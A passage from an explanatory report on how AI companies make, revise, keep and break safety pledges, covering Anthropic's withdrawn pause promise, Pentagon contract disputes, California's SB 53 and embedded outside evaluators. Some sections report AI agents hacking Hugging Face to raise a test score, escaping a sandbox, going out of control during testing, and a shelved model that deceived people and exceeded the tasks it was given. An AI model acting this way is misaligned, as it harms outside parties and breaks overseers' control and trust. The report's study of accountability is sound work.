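| Grok Code Fast 1 | Lie less than half the time on MASK | It was for coding |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Add safeguards against misaligned behavior when a model is highly capable at hacking | The wording was "ambiguous" and covered only models that can also work alone for long periods |
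| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | Run new tests after a "material increase in performance" | It ran on an older model that Google had already tested |

OpenAI's defense of GPT-4.1 was reasonable, because the White House commitments it signed covered only models more powerful than any already released, and OpenAI's reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.1 on many tests. Google's "experimental" label has no such basis in the text of the commitments, and Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as better than its rivals. The Deep Think update scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1, which looks like a material increase whatever model it ran on. Google later said it had run additional safety evaluations.

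The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is the hardest to resolve. OpenAI said that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, but also that it had no robust way to measure this ability, so an outsider couldn't show that the model had reached the limit. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the rule was unambiguous, but no independent body had the authority to decide who was right.

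Denying a lapse can greatly reduce the expected penalty, even when most people hear about the lapse. The earlier example had a gain of 50 and a penalty of 150. Suppose the audience has a 90 percent chance of noticing the lapse but, after hearing the company's defense, only a one-in-three chance of concluding that the company broke its word. The expected penalty is then 45, which is less than the gain, so a company that never meant to keep the pledge would still make it.

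But vague wording can't be the whole explanation, because xAI clearly missed its date. The company could have argued that a plan to publish is not a promise, but it apparently didn't need to, because nobody with power over it demanded an answer. Its rule about MASK was also clear, and breaking it had no visible consequences either. People may have expected so little of xAI that they learned nothing new from its lapses, which in Smith's model would give them no reason to punish it. This is only a guess, since there are so few cases.

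Campaigners also choose targets for practical reasons. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had concerns about other companies too but focused on Google because it was close by. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, where PauseAI UK could protest outside its office and British politicians might expect a reply.

Clearer commitments would at least reduce disputes over whether companies have complied. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an audit of twelve frameworks, found their commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify what evidence would show that a company has fulfilled it, and suggest that companies report their progress after six months. The parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set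 a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the outside testers for each release.

A company can barely meet even a precise rule. Grok 4.1 Thinking, which xAI released after the coding model, scored 49 percent on MASK, just within the limit. Companies can also rewrite a rule before breaking it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its central commitment to pause.

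## AI companies that withdrew, kept or revised a red line

Anthropic's promise to pause was the best-known red line in the AI industry for more than two years, until the company withdrew it on February 24, 2026. Three days later, the US government cut ties with Anthropic because the company would not give up two other red lines, on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. ASL-3 mainly addressed people with modest resources and expertise who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build a model before it had the safeguards to match. Anthropic's *Responsible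 Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had adequate safeguards.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, which included an escape clause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, the 2023 clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

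Employees often described the promise as firmer than that. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him before they sailed past the Sirens. Hubinger has since said that he was only describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move.

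Anthropic benefited because people believed its pledge. According to Mowshowitz, many people who worried about AI saw the policy as a compromise that let Anthropic keep building powerful models because it had promised to stop if they became too dangerous. Habryka thinks the policy also made it more socially acceptable for employees to work there. In the earlier worked example, this goodwill would be part of B, the benefit of a pledge that others believe. Anthropic received it years before keeping the promise looked likely to require much sacrifice.

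Anthropic loosened smaller commitments first. Hubinger had pointed to its promise to work out, by the time it reached ASL-3, what should make it halt after that level. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May it activated ASL-3 safeguards and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which would no longer have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could do this and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. It recorded both changes in a public log, but neither drew a reaction close to that of February 2026.

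### Why Anthropic dropped it

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it wrote that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

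Anthropic had also hoped that a company reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments to act, but it found that governments had moved slowly and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness. And it doubted that any company could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

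Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes the argument about rivals most explicitly. Anthropic wrote that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because an admission would require very expensive safeguards or a pause. A large penalty can therefore make a company less honest about whether it has reached its red line. One of Anthropic's thresholds was a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but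 added that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Version 3.0 no longer had that threshold, only a higher one. A skeptic could say that Anthropic moved the line just as it was about to reach it. Anthropic could answer that it had already promised to report on the main risk behind that threshold for every new model clearly more capable than the one before Opus 4.6, whether or not the new model crossed the line.

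Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a list of safety goals that it described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. It promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did, but turned the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

### Whether a promise its maker can rewrite binds anyone

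Many critics concluded that Anthropic's policy had never really bound it. The company decided when a model had crossed a threshold, and it could change the threshold or what crossing it would trigger. Mowshowitz writes that we now know the policy "did not strongly commit Anthropic to anything". Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether the policy would ever force Anthropic to pause, and by the spring of 2026 traders put the chance at about zero. Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that it should face consequences even if dropping them was right.

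Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, joined Anthropic after it made the original promise. He argues that nobody knew enough in 2023 to choose the right commitments, and that a company bound by a poor one may end up making sacrifices that make nobody safer. He thinks a pause by Anthropic alone might only have encouraged its rivals. Habryka acknowledges that Karnofsky, unlike many of his colleagues, had always described the policy as a weaker kind of commitment. But Karnofsky's 2024 paper recommended delaying development when safeguards weren't ready, although it also suggested escape clauses in case rivals didn't hold back.

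Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They reason that Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, used its escape clause while arguing that it added little to the overall risk, or admitted that it would not keep the promise. They prefer the admission. But they point out that the promise had made releasing a dangerous model riskier for Anthropic's reputation. They expect a company to cause less outrage if it publishes a report calling a model's risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway than if it breaks a promise to pause. They also fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the promise was binding.

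A company that loses trust by rewriting a promise has some reason to keep it, so the critics go too far if they mean that a promise has force only when its maker can't change it. Anthropic reports that, to comply with the policy, it developed better filters against requests for help with weapons, at reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, and it had other reasons not to help anyone build a weapon. Still, it fits the worked example, in which a committed maker kept its pledge through a moderate rise in cost but not a steep one. The policy seems to have held Anthropic to safeguards it could afford, but not to a pause that it thought could make it lose its place in the industry.

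Dropping the promise did Anthropic little measurable harm. Newspapers reported that the company was retreating from its central safety commitment, and some of the people who had followed the policy most closely stopped trusting its promises. There is no sign that customers left. Many of them may never have heard of the policy, and news coverage soon shifted to the Pentagon dispute.

### What the later versions promise

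Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. This is not a commitment, since any company is free to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, goes a little further and says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

The policy still contains two promises to delay, both dependent on competitors. Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic can't match their precautions. "Highly capable" roughly means that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers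 or dramatically speed up AI progress.

The first promise will rarely apply if the race stays close. Amodei wrote in November that American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If Anthropic did get far enough ahead for the promise to apply, it would lapse once the company no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor's safety measures, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. These promises are more honest about what the company will do than the old one was, but they give outsiders little basis for holding it accountable.

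### Two red lines that Anthropic kept

On the day Anthropic released version 3.0, Amodei met the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use and gave the company until Friday, February 27, to agree. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk.

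The lost contract was a small part of Anthropic's income, as the company had announced earlier that month that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. The label was more dangerous because it could drive away any customer that also worked for the military. Anthropic sued, and the first rulings split. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the Pentagon had made under a separate law. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

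Consumers rewarded the company, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store the day after the deadline. But Anthropic's audience had been growing since January, partly because of Super Bowl commercials that mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT, so the dispute can't explain all of the gain.

Anthropic therefore gave up one red line and, in the same week, accepted heavy losses to keep two others. The Pentagon had made a specific demand with a deadline, and the dispute had drawn national attention, so giving in would have been an obvious retreat. The abandoned promise to pause concerned models that did not exist yet, and only Anthropic could tell whether it had reached the limit. Mowshowitz has more hope for a company taking a stand now than for one promising to take a stand later. Anthropic could also survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but it believed that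 a long pause would end its influence over how the industry develops AI.

### OpenAI's deal and the boycott

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal that Friday night. Earlier in the day, Altman had said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and the company said its contract protected them. But OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected, and relied on existing law and its own technical controls to enforce the limits.

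U.S. uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on Saturday from the day before, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower, compared with a typical daily change of about 9 percent that month. The increase was from a low base. If, hypothetically, 1 user in 2,000 deletes the app on a normal day, a 295 percent increase raises that to about 1 in 500. OpenAI had just announced that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users worldwide, so it could withstand many such days.

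The boycott had its clearest effect on the contract. By Monday, Altman was announcing amendments, including a sentence barring intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. He also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use it. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned that week over the deal. Outsiders can't check whether the new wording has changed what the military does. But the company renegotiated within three days of a public outcry, while the earlier complaints about missing safety reports had gone on for months.

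Users probably weren't punishing a broken promise. OpenAI maintained that it had kept its red lines, and most of its customers probably didn't compare the contracts. Many may have objected to any military use of ChatGPT, to the Trump administration, or to a company profiting from a rival's punishment. Organizers had started a campaign called QuitGPT weeks earlier, partly because OpenAI's president had donated to a pro-Trump group. These objections would all be policy effects. Users could also easily switch to Claude, whose maker had just received heavy news coverage.

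OpenAI's earlier retreat supports this reading. In January 2024 the company removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its published rules. This changed its position more clearly than the 2026 deal did, but it caused no comparable rush to delete the app. The change had no immediate victim, no rival had refused to make the same change, and far fewer people heard about it.

### Google's weapons pledge

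Google's case makes it even harder to attribute the boycott of OpenAI to broken promises. Google deleted its promise on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 and later signed a Pentagon deal that legal experts considered more permissive than OpenAI's. If customers mainly punished broken promises, Google should have suffered more than OpenAI, but it faced no comparable boycott.

The comparison is imperfect because Google signed later, when the story was less new, and because people who want to avoid the company must give up far more than a chatbot. Google also retreated in two steps more than a year apart. It had no weapons contract to announce when it deleted the promise, and the deletion was no longer news by the time it signed the deal. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 7 percent the day after the deletion, but that isn't clear evidence of a reaction to it, because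 Alphabet had just reported disappointing growth in its cloud business and plans for much higher spending.

Google's staff did react, with the letter and union campaign described earlier, but mostly to the 2026 contract. In 2018 they stopped a military project before Google had made any pledge. Their power therefore seems to have come more from the shortage of people with their skills than from the pledge.

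| Pledge | What the company did | Who reacted | Measured cost or gain | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Dropped it, February 2026 | Press, AI safety community | Lost trust; no known loss of customers | Critics still cite it; commercial effect not visible |
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance or autonomous weapons | Kept it, February 2026 | Pentagon, consumers | Lost a contract worth up to $200 million; gained users | Litigation for months; lasting gain unclear |
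| OpenAI: support for similar limits | Signed a disputed deal, February 2026 | Users, some staff | US uninstalls up 295% in a day; one senior resignation | Outcry within days; amended contract remained |
| Google: no weapons or abusive surveillance | Deleted it, February 2025; signed a military deal in 2026 | Mostly staff | About 1,000 signatures; no known loss of users | Main protest came more than a year after the deletion |

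By September 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI looked badly damaged. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as winning the AI race after two profitable quarters, and both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Anthropic's success shows that a company can be punished by the government for keeping a pledge without being ruined. It doesn't show that the stand against the Pentagon helped the company, because much of its growth came from its tools for programmers.

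### Restraint that no red line required

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get a higher score on an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Its CEO, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the pause and called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Both companies were reacting to events, and neither cited a published threshold that required it to stop.

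In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

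OpenAI gave up a product launch, which is stronger evidence of caution than another promise would have been. But customers might leave over a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back even without a safety pledge. Holding back a model that worked well for customers and endangered only outsiders would be more revealing.

Anthropic's delay is closer to that case. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies should slow down so that safety work could keep pace. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking on its own was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He left limits on speed to agreements with other companies and governments. Then, on November 30, he revealed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic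 had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January.

He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The delay is a sunk cost signal if those employees would otherwise have been building a stronger model, because Anthropic can't recover the lost time.

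Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic was continuing smaller-scale research, so delaying one training run by six weeks need not delay its later models by as much. Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, and says Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

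### Employees and recruits

Employees may have done more than any published pledge to bring about the summer's training pauses. After the July incidents, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, suggested that the pauses were a success for the letter.

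The timing doesn't prove that the letter led the companies to stop training, because the same incidents prompted the letter and gave the companies a reason to stop. Altman attributed OpenAI's pause to the breach. But employees know what is happening inside a company long before customers do, which raises p, the chance in the worked example that somebody notices a retreat. They can also leave for a competitor, which raises a, the penalty that follows.

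Anthropic has formalized part of its employees' role in checking whether it keeps its commitments. Since version 3.0 of its policy, it has expanded the channels through which staff can report suspected breaches. It also promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Until July, it had promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said that some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew, but the change means fewer people can check what it tells the public.

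Amodei also uses new recruits to put pressure on competitors. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to improve their chances of getting the job, which would give other companies a false impression of how much recruits care about it.

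Even if Amodei is right, he describes companies gaining recruits by adopting a practice. An audience cost would require people to leave a company, or refuse to join it, because it had dropped one. Mowshowitz writes that people made major life decisions based on what they believed Anthropic had promised. Yet Anthropic was still attractive enough after February to compete for the best researchers, and nobody has published figures on how many people turned it down because of the change.

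### Did earlier statements make restraint more likely?

Amodei would have looked like a hypocrite if he had started training the next model on schedule after his September essay, in which he told other companies to slow down. Jordan and colleagues found that people judge hypocrites harshly. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) similarly argued that after such a public announcement in November, Anthropic could hardly keep racing in secret without an employee exposing it.

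Amodei may have acted on the beliefs that led him to write the essay, in which case publishing it made no difference. Waiting was also less risky for Anthropic because OpenAI had just lost time over GPT-6.1 Astra. Another reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, because Anthropic announced the delay after it had begun and had never published the original schedule.

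Critics had doubted the company's motives for months. In June, when Anthropic called for a global mechanism to slow AI down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Karpf asks why, even if Amodei is sincere, anyone should let the company that is winning the race, and is about to sell shares, decide how fast the race should go. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions.

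So far, there is little evidence that Anthropic's published promise to pause training made it more likely to do so. Anthropic is not known to have paused training because of the promise in the two and a half years it was in force, but it has held back training twice since dropping the promise. Models were weaker in the earlier period, so there may have been less reason to stop, and the policy may have prevented some emergencies by pushing the company to prepare. In April, Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt the company, though he did not specify how long the pause would have to be.

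## Laws and outside evaluators that raise the price of breaking an AI pledge

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it. A voluntary promise gains legal force when a government can penalize the company for breaking it. Legislators can require companies to follow the rules they publish, prosecutors can treat a false promise as deception, and regulators can demand a promise in return for their approval.

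### What California requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The law addresses catastrophic risks, which *California SB 53* (2025) defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

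Each company still chooses its own thresholds, and none has to promise a pause. A company can comply easily by publishing weak rules, but it breaks the law if it publishes a strict rule and ignores it.

Companies can also change their rules. They must review their frameworks at least once a year, and they have 30 days after any material change to publish the new version and a justification. They can make the change without approval or advance notice, so a company that is about to exceed one of its own limits can loosen the limit first. But it must publish the change, unlike the 320 companies whose emissions targets disappeared without any announcement.

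The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a company is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework, so a company that misread its own framework might still be liable for violating it.

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. When Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year, the company took in $1 million about every 40 minutes. Unless a court counted many violations, the fine alone would not stop a company from releasing a valuable model.

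A court ruling could hurt a company more than the fine, because it would settle whether the company had broken its word. In the earlier example of a company that denied a lapse, a ruling that convinced everyone who noticed the lapse would raise the expected penalty from 45 to 135.

### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and closely resembles California's SB 53. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after it became law, but has since backed stronger versions in New York and Illinois, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, so companies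 may doubt that these laws will last.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories agree to write a safety framework and to give it to the EU's AI Office, along with a report on each of their riskiest models. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance another way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies for violating the Act, up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $14 billion, the maximum would be $420 million.

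### When a broken promise counts as deception

Consumer-protection law can apply to a safety promise even where no AI law does. American regulators can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The Federal Trade Commission has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook settled such a case in 2011 and accepted an order to stop misleading its users. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

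A promise about the future is harder to challenge legally than a false description of the present. A company deceives people if it never meant to keep its promise, or if it falsely says it is keeping it. If it was sincere and later changed its mind openly, it has a much better defense. Jordan and colleagues similarly found that people resent hypocrites mainly for sending a false signal. Courts also tend to dismiss vague boasts, such as a claim to take safety seriously, as ordinary sales talk.

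Penalties under these laws can exceed those in SB 53 because a court may count each misled customer as a separate violation. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, under its law against deceptive practices and on several other grounds. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). If a court counted 100,000 misled Floridians separately, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion.

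### The first complaint under SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" in cybersecurity. A model at that level can remove obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, so OpenAI added safeguards against misuse as a precaution.

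The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out other safeguards that its framework required at this level, which were meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. OpenAI replied that the "ambiguous" rule covered only models that could also work alone for long periods, which it calls long-range autonomy. It said it had clarified this in the safety report that accompanied the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

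OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but it said the model had not shown this ability in indirect tests and that its internal experts agreed. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had listed it as one of the "research categories", areas where the company was still working to understand the threats and develop its tests.

The company was also more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. It assumed the model might have dangerous hacking skills because it couldn't rule them out, but it accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

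OpenAI may have described its original intention accurately, but it clarified the rule only when it released a model that benefited from the clarification. SB 53 would have let it rewrite the rule beforehand and publish its reasons, which would have taken little effort. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

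The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December it had announced no case over the release. A court could decide what the framework required, but only if the attorney general brings a case. Ten months later, the public still doesn't know whether OpenAI broke the law.

### The promises OpenAI made to restructure

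OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could object when it wanted to give investors a larger stake. While reviewing its plans in 2025, they told its board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. In a letter quoted by MLex, they added that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices".

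The restructuring went ahead that October. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) announced that Rob Bonta had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". The terms let a safety committee stop the release of a model and required directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions. A coalition of more than 50 civic, labor and philanthropic groups thought the terms were too weak and asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

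The attack on Hugging Face in July tested these promises. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued it on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict control while failing to follow its internal policies. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations.

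The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business, whether or not it has made promises to the state. Bonta may have chosen them because a general promise to prioritize safety is hard to enforce. OpenAI could argue at length about what counts as a priority. A claim of constant monitoring is easier to test because investigators can compare it with the company's records. The restructuring shows that a regulator can get safety promises from a company that needs its approval, but the regulator would have a stronger case later if it demanded specific ones.

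### A lawsuit based on the companies' own warnings

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX four days before California sued OpenAI. They also used the unfair competition law, and they asked a San Francisco court to stop the five companies from developing more advanced AI. Most of the opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describe the summer's hacking incidents and the warnings of the companies' own leaders. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things will go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors, in the filing for its share sale, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic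 AI accident.

The nonprofits use these warnings as evidence that the companies knew of the danger and carried on. The warnings aren't pledges, and the nonprofits don't need to show that anyone went back on one. The suit may still fail, since private groups can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. If it succeeds, frank warnings will become a legal risk for companies, because an executive who had never discussed the dangers in public would have given the nonprofits less to quote.

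### Evaluators inside the companies

A law does little to deter a company from breaking a pledge if nobody finds out, and SB 53 would not have exposed the Hugging Face attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law requires companies to report incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. The state learned more once it could demand answers, and its complaint says OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

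Companies have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's permission, though the company can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is a little generous, because bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation.

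OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

Several evaluators could be much more likely than one to detect a retreat. If each of four groups had an independent 30 percent chance of noticing it, at least one would notice 76 percent of the time. But adding more groups wouldn't help if the retreat happened in a part of the company outside all their agreed scopes. Delay could also matter, since a report that appears after a model's release can't prevent it.

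These arrangements are still much better than the audits of the White House commitments, which relied on what companies chose to publish. An evaluator who can read internal records and talk to staff might find out whether OpenAI really ran a test it promised to run. The arrangements are too new for anyone to know whether an evaluator will publicly accuse its host of breaking a promise.

### Staff who might report a retreat

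Evaluators also depend on employees who know where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

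Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI has good reasons to control sensitive information, some of which could help a thief or a competitor. But even if its account is accurate, the firings could make other employees more cautious. An employee who suspects that the company has skipped a required test may not know which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, and now has a clearer idea that a mistake could get them fired. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

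SB 53 gives such employees only partial protection. It covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarizes. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The protection does not extend to disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who wants to report a retreat from a pledge is therefore legally safer going to the attorney general than to an outside evaluator, even though the evaluator may understand the problem better.

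In August 2026, two months before the firings, 15 state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI demanding that it make sure no employee suffered for lawful whistleblowing (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI's November agreement with METR may also help if it makes clear to employees what they can share.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

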